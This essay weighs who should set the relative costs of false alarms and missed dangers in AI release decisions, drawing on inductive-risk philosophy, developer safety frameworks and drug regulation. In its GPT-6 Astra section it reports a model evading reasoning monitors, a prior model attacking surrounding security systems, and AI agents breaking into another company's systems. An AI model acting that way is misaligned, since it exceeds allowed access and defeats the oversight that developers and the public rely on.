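# Who is entitled to set the relative costs of AI false alarms and missed dangers

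## Two kinds of error and why their relative cost is a value judgement

AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models and decide whether to release them, test new models before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests are rarely conclusive, so a developer may judge a dangerous model harmless or a harmless one dangerous.

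A release decision can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is judging a safe AI system dangerous, and so delaying, restricting or stopping it unnecessarily. A *missed danger* is judging a dangerous system safe, and so releasing or using it. (The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, writing about technology generally, calls the risks of these two errors producer risk and public risk.) A false alarm costs the developer money and deprives other people of the system's benefits. A missed danger can injure or kill people, including some who never used the system. Someone who thinks a missed danger is worse still has to say how much worse, because that determines how much evidence of danger is enough to stop a release. Since one release can affect many people, it also matters who makes that judgement on their behalf.

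### From error weights to a decision

Suppose evaluators estimate a 5% chance that a new model would cause serious harm if released, and nobody disputes the estimate. Whether the developer should release it still depends on the *error weights*, the relative costs that someone assigns to a false alarm and a missed danger.

Call these costs C(false alarm) and C(missed danger), and call the probability of danger p. Releasing the model is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost of releasing it is p × C(missed danger). Holding it back is a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost of holding it back is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Holding back is the cheaper choice when

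p × C(missed danger) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed danger)).

The right-hand side is the *danger threshold*, the probability of danger above which the developer should hold the system back. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same rule for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the result, so the developer can use the rule without putting a figure on a catastrophe, by saying how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed danger. Elkan also warns that people easily measure different costs from different baselines. To avoid that, each cost here means how much worse the error would leave things than the right decision would have in the same circumstances.

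| Weights (false alarm to missed danger) | Danger threshold | Decision when the chance of danger is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | Release |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | Release |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | Release |
| 1 to 19 | 5% | Either (the costs are equal) |
| 1 to 99 | 1% | Hold back |

Suppose two people agree on every fact about a model, including that it has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The first gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a missed danger a weight of 4. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of 0.2 and holding it back an expected cost of 0.95, so the first person would release it. The second uses weights of 1 and 99, which raises the expected cost of releasing it to 4.95, so the second person would hold it back. More testing would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the probability of danger below 1%, where both would release, or above 20%, where both would hold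 back.

Stopping a model that is 95% likely to be safe follows a sort of reasoning that people accept elsewhere. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the case of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect: it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off with a bad one. Waiting for proof of danger also involves a value judgement. Someone who would hold a model back only once danger was 95% probable would be treating a false alarm as nineteen times as bad as a missed danger.

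The rule also works in reverse, so an observer can infer a person's weights from the point at which that person would act. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) do this in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. If a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more, but not if it was lower, he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues suggest that men's thresholds might run from about 10% to 40%, which means that a missed cancer could count from nine times down to one and a half times as much as an unnecessary biopsy.

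AI developers' rules also imply a relative cost for the two errors, though the numbers are harder to work out. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), leading AI companies currently use capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt) to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and they often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that such thresholds can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. A company that halts at one level of ability but continues at a slightly lower one has taken a position on the relative cost of the two errors, even if it never wrote down a ratio.

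### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science came to the same point while arguing about something else, namely whether scientists can do their work without making value judgements. Both sides could grant that values affect which problems scientists choose to study. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter the reasoning itself. With a later clarification about whom the mistakes affect, the argument runs like this:

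1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts or rejects one may be wrong.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Where a mistake would affect people outside science, how bad it would be is an ethical question.
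6. So scientists, as scientists, make ethical value judgements.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control. We would want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, because people may die if we are wrong. We would accept less confidence that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also asked how probable the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, needed it to be that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and why they did not insist on a higher probability. He did not know the answers, and he wondered whether the scientists had even considered the question in that form.

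The term "inductive risk" comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it in his essay *Science and Human Values* (1960, revised 1965) for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. A rule for accepting hypotheses has four possible outcomes: one may accept a truth, reject a falsehood, accept a falsehood or reject a truth. Hempel argued that nobody can say whether such a rule is good without first assigning a value to each outcome. He also held that value judgements are not evidence for or against a hypothesis. In the example of the AI model, fear of a catastrophe may be a reason to lower the danger threshold from 20% to 1%, but it is no reason to raise the evaluators' estimate from 5% to 10%.

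Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to the earlier stages of research. She examined research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals. Toxicologists must choose a level of statistical significance, which sets how striking a result must be before they count it as an effect. A stricter level gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both. Douglas found similar risks of error in choosing a method and in classifying and interpreting the data. People who evaluate AI models make comparable choices when they decide how many attempts to give a model at a task, or whether a half-successful attempt counts. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to a machine-learning contest in predicting people's life outcomes. Wrongly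 concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make social policy less effective, while the opposite mistake could inflate hopes for algorithmic decisions and harm the people a policy is meant to help.

### Jeffrey's reply

The best-known objection is to premise 1. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) denied that a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses at all. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decisions to others.

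His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is safe might be high enough to justify inoculating the monkey but too low for the child. A scientist who declared the batch safe, or unsafe, could not serve both. Adopting the strictest standard would not help, because it would be too strict whenever less was at stake. If the scientist reports a probability, the physician and the veterinarian can each apply their own values to it.

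Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered it three years earlier. He wrote that stating that the probability is p is itself accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. But he conceded that Rudner's point was among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and perhaps a fatal one.

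Logically, the exchange is closer to a draw than to a win for Rudner, since a person can be 5% confident of something without first accepting a further claim about that confidence. Later writers have divided along similar lines. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, hold that the argument shows only that scientists can be wrong, which nobody denies. In their view, science's own standards are enough to determine when evidence suffices, and adding social values would make its conclusions harder to justify. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, takes the middle position that an ideal scientist would not be forced to use ethical values but in some cases ought to.

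Douglas has a more practical answer to Jeffrey, which is harder to rebut. Before a probability reaches the people who must act on it, researchers have taken many small risks of error that are never made public, so decision-makers cannot reweigh them. The 5% in the example depends on choices about which tests to run and how to read the results, and other competent, honest evaluators might have arrived at 3% or 8%. There is a separate literature on how evaluators should handle such choices in their reports.

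Even if Jeffrey is right that evaluators can deliver a figure free of ethical judgement, the developer must still decide whether to release the model, and whether 5% is too high depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. Jeffrey never denied this. His physician and his veterinarian can act on the scientist's figure only because each supplies the values that the scientist left out. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also separate what science should accept from what people should do. Somebody must still supply the weights, whether or not the argument from inductive risk succeeds.

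Jeffrey's division of labour also depends on the physician and the veterinarian making separate decisions, so that neither has to accept the other's standard. A man who fears cancer more than surgery can have his biopsy at a 10% risk while his neighbour waits for 40%. But releasing an AI model is one decision with one threshold, and it covers people who would have set that threshold at very different levels. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise draws on the difference between private and public decisions. She agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument as he gave it, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

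### Choosing the weights and being entitled to choose them

Disputes over whether to release a model often fail to separate three questions: how likely the danger is, how much weight to give a false alarm relative to a missed danger, and who is entitled to set that weight.

The likelihood of danger is a question of evidence, and people with technical knowledge are better placed than others to judge it. They may not be able to give a single number, though. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers who rely only on credible assumptions must often report a range. The disagreement can be clear even with a range. If the evaluators could say only that the chance of danger lay between 2% and 10%, someone with weights of 1 to 4 would still release the model, and someone with weights of 1 to 99 would still hold it back.

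How to set the weights is an ethical question that knowledge of the danger cannot settle. Hempel imagined consulting a being that could foresee in complete detail every consequence of every available choice. We would still have to decide which of the possible futures was best. Some weights are nonetheless more reasonable than others, and people can argue about them and may change their minds when they learn what a particular harm involves. An analyst can also help without taking sides. Manski cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it proper for economists to work out the consequences of value judgements they do not share. An evaluator could likewise fill in every row of the table above and let others choose a row. But Manski reports that economists who study policy often choose the values themselves, guided by a mix of guesses about society's values, studies of what people prefer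 and mathematical convenience.

Having good judgement about the weights does not by itself give someone the right to impose them. A doctor may correctly think that a patient is foolish to wait for a 40% risk of cancer before having a biopsy, but the decision is still the patient's. Similarly, a company might choose weights that most thoughtful people would endorse and yet have no authority to choose them for everyone, while a body with full authority might choose badly. Dressel describes the corresponding worry that when scientists' values shape findings other people must rely on, the scientists narrow those people's choices without their consent. A decision is *legitimate* when the people subject to it have adequate reason to accept it as made by the right people in the right way, even if they disagree with it.

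There are four main candidates for setting the relative weights of false alarms and missed dangers. Developers might set them, since they build the models, know them best and already make most release decisions. Experts and regulators might set them, because weighing hazards takes specialist knowledge and independence from the companies. The public might set them, directly or through elected representatives, because everyone should have a say in a choice that binds them. Or the weights might require the consent of the people who would suffer if the evaluators missed a danger, whether or not they use the system.

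## Leaving the weights to AI developers

AI developers already set error weights, because they decide whether to release their own models. The weights usually result from a series of smaller decisions, most of which look technical, rather than from choosing a ratio.

### How a developer reaches a release decision

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published *safety frameworks*, policies that describe how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In the usual procedure, the developer first names capability thresholds, such as the ability to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. Its evaluators then test each new model for those abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, engineers add safeguards, for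 example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by monitoring what it does. The company's leaders then judge whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

The first step, setting a threshold, already involves weighing the two errors. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also delays more harmless ones, so whoever sets it is trading missed dangers against false alarms. The same is true of the safety margin, the gap between the ability that triggers action and the ability the developer thinks would be dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend such margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A wide margin makes sense to someone who thinks a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, but someone who weighs the two about equally would see it mostly as lost time.

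A less visible choice is whether to limit total risk or only *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Suppose that models now on the market create a 5% chance of a serious attack in the coming year, and that a new model would raise it to 6%. A developer that limits total risk to 2% would have to withhold the model, but if it applied the same limit to marginal risk, it could release the model, which adds only one percentage point. There is a good argument for using marginal risk, since withholding a model prevents nothing if attackers can do the same damage with a rival's. But developers create the baseline themselves. If five of them each add one point, the total rises from 5% to 10%, even though each stays within its limit. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that the practice could weaken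 standards across the industry.

### One release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, is an example of this procedure. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond "High", the level below. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. These definitions contain choices about weights. A model that needed a person's help at one stage of an attack might do nearly as much harm and still fall short of Critical.

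OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It acted on a possible danger without waiting for proof. Its danger threshold for that decision was evidently low, which is reasonable when the precaution delays work by a few weeks.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file.

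The company then had to judge its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The company concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning.

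The word "sufficiently" reflects a judgment about how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. The 91.5% refusal rate was measured on a set of test requests, and refusals are only one of several layers of protection. Whether the layers together are enough depends on how much risk of severe harm is tolerable, and none of the three announcements gives a figure for that. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model's abilities. Such testers can improve the estimate of danger, but OpenAI decided how to act on it.

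OpenAI warned that false alarms from its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer networks. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it gives accounts it considers higher-risk a model that refuses more. A developer can therefore set different danger thresholds within one release, which qualifies the earlier point that one release means one threshold for everybody. But it can only vary the threshold among its customers, not for others at risk, such as a hospital whose network an attacker might target.

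### What the frameworks commit developers to

If developers set the weights, other people need a way to find out what those weights are. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, checked how far the twelve published frameworks allow this. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

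The most relevant criteria concern *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining one. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a tolerance is only implicit in a company's safeguards, outsiders cannot easily examine it or notice when the company loosens it. Most of the companies also did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

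These percentages compare companies with an ideal framework that SaferAI's own researchers helped devise, and they measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company could have a careful, consistent view of the two errors and never publish it. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not only the result of an impossible standard.

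The EU's AI Act goes further, placing legal duties concerning large-scale risks on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter (2025) requires signatories to set a risk acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for how much risk they will tolerate. For each main type of risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They must also give their framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own.

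### Weights that developers have stated openly

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with the technology. He excluded catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. He told another interviewer that he would not accept a 10% chance of AI killing people by the end of the decade.

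That last remark comes close to giving a ratio. Someone who would refuse a 10% risk must regard the missed danger as more than nine times as bad as the false alarm. But this is only a lower bound. It fits weights of 1 to 10 as well as 1 to 1,000, and a developer using the second pair would stop a model at a danger of about 0.1%. Few people would dispute the bound, and Altman's critics objected mainly to who was setting it. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, rejected the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should decide for everyone else. His state had just asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party.

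Anthropic's position became public in October, when Politico published a leaked draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

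The figures come from SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and uses the same numbers to define the catastrophic risks those frameworks must address. Anthropic's draft used them as a condition for stopping a release. A minimum of 50 casualties may be a sensible way to decide which risks a company must write about, but as a condition for stopping a release, it means this power could leave a model expected to kill 40 people on the market.

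Much of the criticism was about error weights. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft therefore listed the harms of a false alarm but not those of a missed danger. The government would have to show a risk of mass casualties before the court weighed these harms, so that description is slightly unfair, but the judge's instructions would still mention only reasons to refuse the order.

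Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Cimino said that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage figures, and he promised to revise the preemption clause, which would override some state safety laws. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. Cimino had compared the court procedure with emergency orders against workplace hazards, and Mowshowitz objected that those hazards are of an ordinary size, whereas some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the preemption clause had been too broad. According to the Chinese news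 site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, he also backed compulsory testing and measures to delay or block dangerous releases, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested in November that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal would measure ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to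 manipulate. A common limit would at least stop each company from using its rivals' releases as an excuse. But the two companies were debating how to measure ability, and even with a better measure they would still have to decide how much danger to tolerate at a given level of ability.

### Reasons for leaving the choice to developers

The case for letting developers set the weights rests on speed, the freedom to trade, the penalties a careless company would face, and the developers' knowledge of the system.

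Developers can act quickly. OpenAI published its August warning the day after it concluded, from evaluations it had run over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical abilities, and it had already begun pausing work. A legislature could not have reacted so quickly, and a regulator might not even have known. But only the pause had to happen fast. The release came almost four weeks later, which was long enough for somebody else to have reviewed it. A person can also make a quick decision without choosing the weights, as a pilot does when abandoning a take-off in seconds by following limits that other people worked out long before. Speed therefore supports letting developers stop a model on their own authority much more strongly than it supports letting them release one.

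The argument from freedom starts from the idea that a company may sell what it has made, and its customers may buy it, unless someone can show good reason to interfere. People take risks with power tools and motorcycles on this basis. Altman's appeal to people's agency is an argument of this kind. So is his view, reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026), that letting a single laboratory hold advanced AI and share out the gains would be an unacceptable trade-off.

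This works well for risks that stay with the buyer but badly for risks to third parties. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in. Anthropic's draft bill also accepts that the freedom to sell has limits, because it would let a court override that freedom once enough people were in danger. The remaining dispute is about where those limits should be, which freedom of trade alone cannot settle.

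If each developer sets its own weights, the least cautious one can also decide for everyone. Suppose five companies have similar models, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Four treat a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a false alarm and hold their models back. The fifth treats it as only 4 times as bad and releases its model. The public is then exposed to a risk based on weights that most developers rejected. A defender of discretion could point out that competition corrects excessive caution, since a useful model that one company wrongly withholds will reach the public through another. But other companies' good judgement can't undo the harm if one company releases a dangerous model.

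Another argument for leaving the weights to developers is that they already have reason to take missed dangers seriously, since a disaster caused by their model could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Concern for reputation does have some effect. Anthropic promised changes to its draft within days of the criticism, though the criticism was possible only because of a leak. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment, particularly when it affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

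Legal penalties are currently weaker. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, while its threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments also encourages them to make vague ones. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Lawsuits could lead to much larger payments, but a company cannot pay more than it has. A false alarm, meanwhile, is certain to bring lost sales and user complaints right away.

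### Does knowing the system give authority over the weights?

The remaining reason is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. They know how they trained the model, which tests they ran and abandoned, and where the safeguards are weak. Their evidence is indispensable for estimating the probability of danger, but it can be shared. Both Altman and Amodei have said they support giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

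Setting the weights requires knowing what happens to patients when a hospital's computers fail, or how a town copes without power, and then deciding how much those losses count against the benefits of an earlier release. Training a model teaches a company little about such losses and gives it no special standing to decide how much they count. Developers do understand the harm from false alarms well, because they can see what customers would do with the model and what a delay would cost. That is a reason to consult them, but also to expect their view of the two errors to be lopsided.

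A more careful defence of developers is that the facts and the weights cannot be fully separated in practice. Douglas argued that toxicologists make many small choices between the two kinds of error before anyone sees a result, and the same is true of people who test AI systems. OpenAI's staff had to decide what counts as a "hardened" system and how many failed refusals were too many, and no outside body could have made each of those choices for them. Some discretion is therefore unavoidable, but it can be limited. An outside body could tell a developer to treat a missed danger as, say, 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and then ask it to show that its thresholds and margins fit that ratio. The developer would still make many decisions within that limit, as an engineer does when designing a bridge to a given safety standard.

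Developers have a strong claim to be more cautious than such a standard requires. A company may ordinarily decline to sell a product for any reason, and the people who would have bought it lose a benefit that nobody promised them. A company that wants to be less cautious needs a further argument, because it would be putting other people's lives at greater risk.

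## Leaving the weights to experts and regulators

In most dangerous industries, regulators rather than companies decide how safe a product must be. Aviation regulators set the acceptable chance of a catastrophic aircraft failure, and drug regulators decide how strong the evidence for a new medicine must be. On the technocratic view, specialists outside AI companies should likewise decide how much weight to give false alarms relative to missed dangers.

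### The case for consistent weights

Money spent on reducing one danger can't be spent on another, so inconsistent weights lead to avoidable deaths. Shrader-Frechette (1991) reports in *Risk and Rationality* that US safety rules once implied spending $30,000 to save the life of a car passenger and $5 million to save the life of a steelworker. At those rates, the money that saved one steelworker could have saved more than 160 passengers. Probably nobody would have defended that trade if asked. It arose because officials made decisions about cars and steel separately.

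*The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) describes the view of the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi that officials typically overreact to rare but striking hazards, such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. They wanted officials to save as many lives as the available resources allow. Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants set priorities across all the agencies that regulate risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people frightened of a vivid harm tend to ignore how unlikely it is, and that adding up costs and benefits corrects for this.

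Technocrats also point out that false alarms can kill. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, in an article for Econlib, an economics website, cite a calculation that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. A safety rule that makes people poorer can therefore shorten their lives. Wrongly holding back an AI model that would have sped up medical research may also cause deaths, though nobody will be able to identify the victims. A specialist can at least try to estimate those deaths and count them equally with the deaths from a missed danger.

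### How experts arrive at a limit

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from the risks that society already accepts. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with the benefits people got from them. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards imposed on them, such as power stations. A regulator could apply this to AI by finding an imposed hazard with comparable benefits and holding AI to the same level of risk.

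Starr's method resembles working out a patient's weights from the risk at which he would have a biopsy, but the patient knows the risk and makes a choice. The method counts people who stay beside a chemical plant as accepting the danger, even though they may not know how dangerous it is or may be unable to afford to move.

A second method puts a price on small changes in risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. Together they receive $10 million a year, and on average one of them dies. Economists call that $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. It prices small risks spread across many people, not one person's certain death, which most people would not accept for any amount of money.

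*Cost-benefit analysis* adds such values to a policy's other gains and losses. If each death avoided is valued at $10 million, a rule that costs $500 million and is expected to prevent 100 deaths passes, because the deaths avoided are worth $1 billion. Since 1981, US presidents have required agencies to analyse major regulations this way, and an office under the president reviews the results. Linnerooth-Buyer explains that a policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

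Linnerooth-Buyer also finds a conflict within the technocratic case. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to respect what people want, but saving the most lives does so only if people care about nothing except their chance of survival. She compares two groups of 1,000 people. In one, each person runs a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and in the other, there is a 1 in 1,000 risk that everyone dies together. Both cases have one expected death, so a regulator who counts only lives would treat them alike. Many people would pay more to prevent the shared disaster, and she argues that economists are too quick to call such preferences irrational. The worst missed dangers in AI would be shared disasters, so two experts could agree on the expected number of deaths and still disagree about how bad the risk was.

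Some regulators set a numerical risk limit themselves and require companies to show that they meet it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of US aviation, where a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, companies must keep reducing a risk that falls between two such limits until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

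Engineers derived the aviation figure from past accident rates. Airliners had been averaging about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each must occur less than once in a billion flight-hours to keep accidents from system failures at that rate. The calculation depends on a judgement that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than old ones, and someone who thought the old ones too dangerous would have chosen a stricter figure.

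### Drug approval: deriving the weights from disease

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. If it approves a useless drug, patients suffer side effects without any benefit, which corresponds to a missed danger. If it rejects a drug that works, patients go without treatment, which corresponds to a false alarm. By convention, a trial must give a useless drug only a 2.5% chance of passing.

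Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether one figure can suit every disease. They rated the harm each error does to a patient from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For a wrongful rejection, they used the severity of the disease, calculated from the deaths and disability it causes among people who have it. For a wrongful approval, they used the average severity of harm from medical treatment, which was 0.07, and applied it to every drug. They assumed an even chance that a new drug works and included harm from the trial itself, such as the delay in getting a good drug to everyone else. They then looked for the trial size and pass mark that would minimize the total expected harm.

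| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The differences come mainly from the weights. For pancreatic cancer, a wrongful rejection is about ten times as bad as a wrongful approval. The FDA should therefore refuse a drug only if the chance that it is useless, given the trial results, is above 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), or 91%. This is the same rule that gives the danger threshold for an AI model. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 40%. With these weights, the conventional 2.5% limit on a trial's false-positive rate is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019),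 the published version of the analysis, gives optimal false-positive rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Montazerhodjat and Lo call the method objective because the costs come from published health data. But those data measure only the amount of death and disability. Treating harm from a drug as exactly as bad as the same amount of harm from a disease is a moral choice. Someone who thinks a regulator is more to blame for letting a company poison patients than for failing to cure them would give wrongful approvals more weight and want a lower rate in every row of the table.

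The results also depend heavily on a factual estimate of the chance that a drug works. For a new pancreatic cancer drug, raising that chance from 50% to 60% raises the best false-approval rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. The FDA can make this estimate better than anyone else because it sees confidential results from across the industry. Montazerhodjat and Lo would therefore have a board of patients' representatives advise on how much weight to give each error and leave the final decision to the FDA.

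### Drug approval: asking the patients

*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) later took the weights from patients themselves. In a survey, people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices that differed in how much life they added, how active the patient could be, and how often they caused complications or death. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much worse off patients would be after each kind of error.

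Their main example was a device that, if it worked, would give a patient an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. It would also raise the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the risk of complications by 10 points. On average, patients' answers implied that approving a useless device was about 3.5 times as bad as rejecting a good one. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best false-approval rate was 3.2%. The usual 2.5% would suit patients who thought wrongful approval was about five times as bad as wrongful rejection.

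The average hid a large disagreement among patients. For those most willing to take risks, many of whom already had a heart device, the best rate was 9.4%. For the most cautious, the device was not worth having even if it worked, so the method would reject it without a trial. The FDA and device makers helped pay for the research, and the makers would gain from easier approval. But the results for cautious patients go against the makers' interests, so the funding is less likely to explain the findings.

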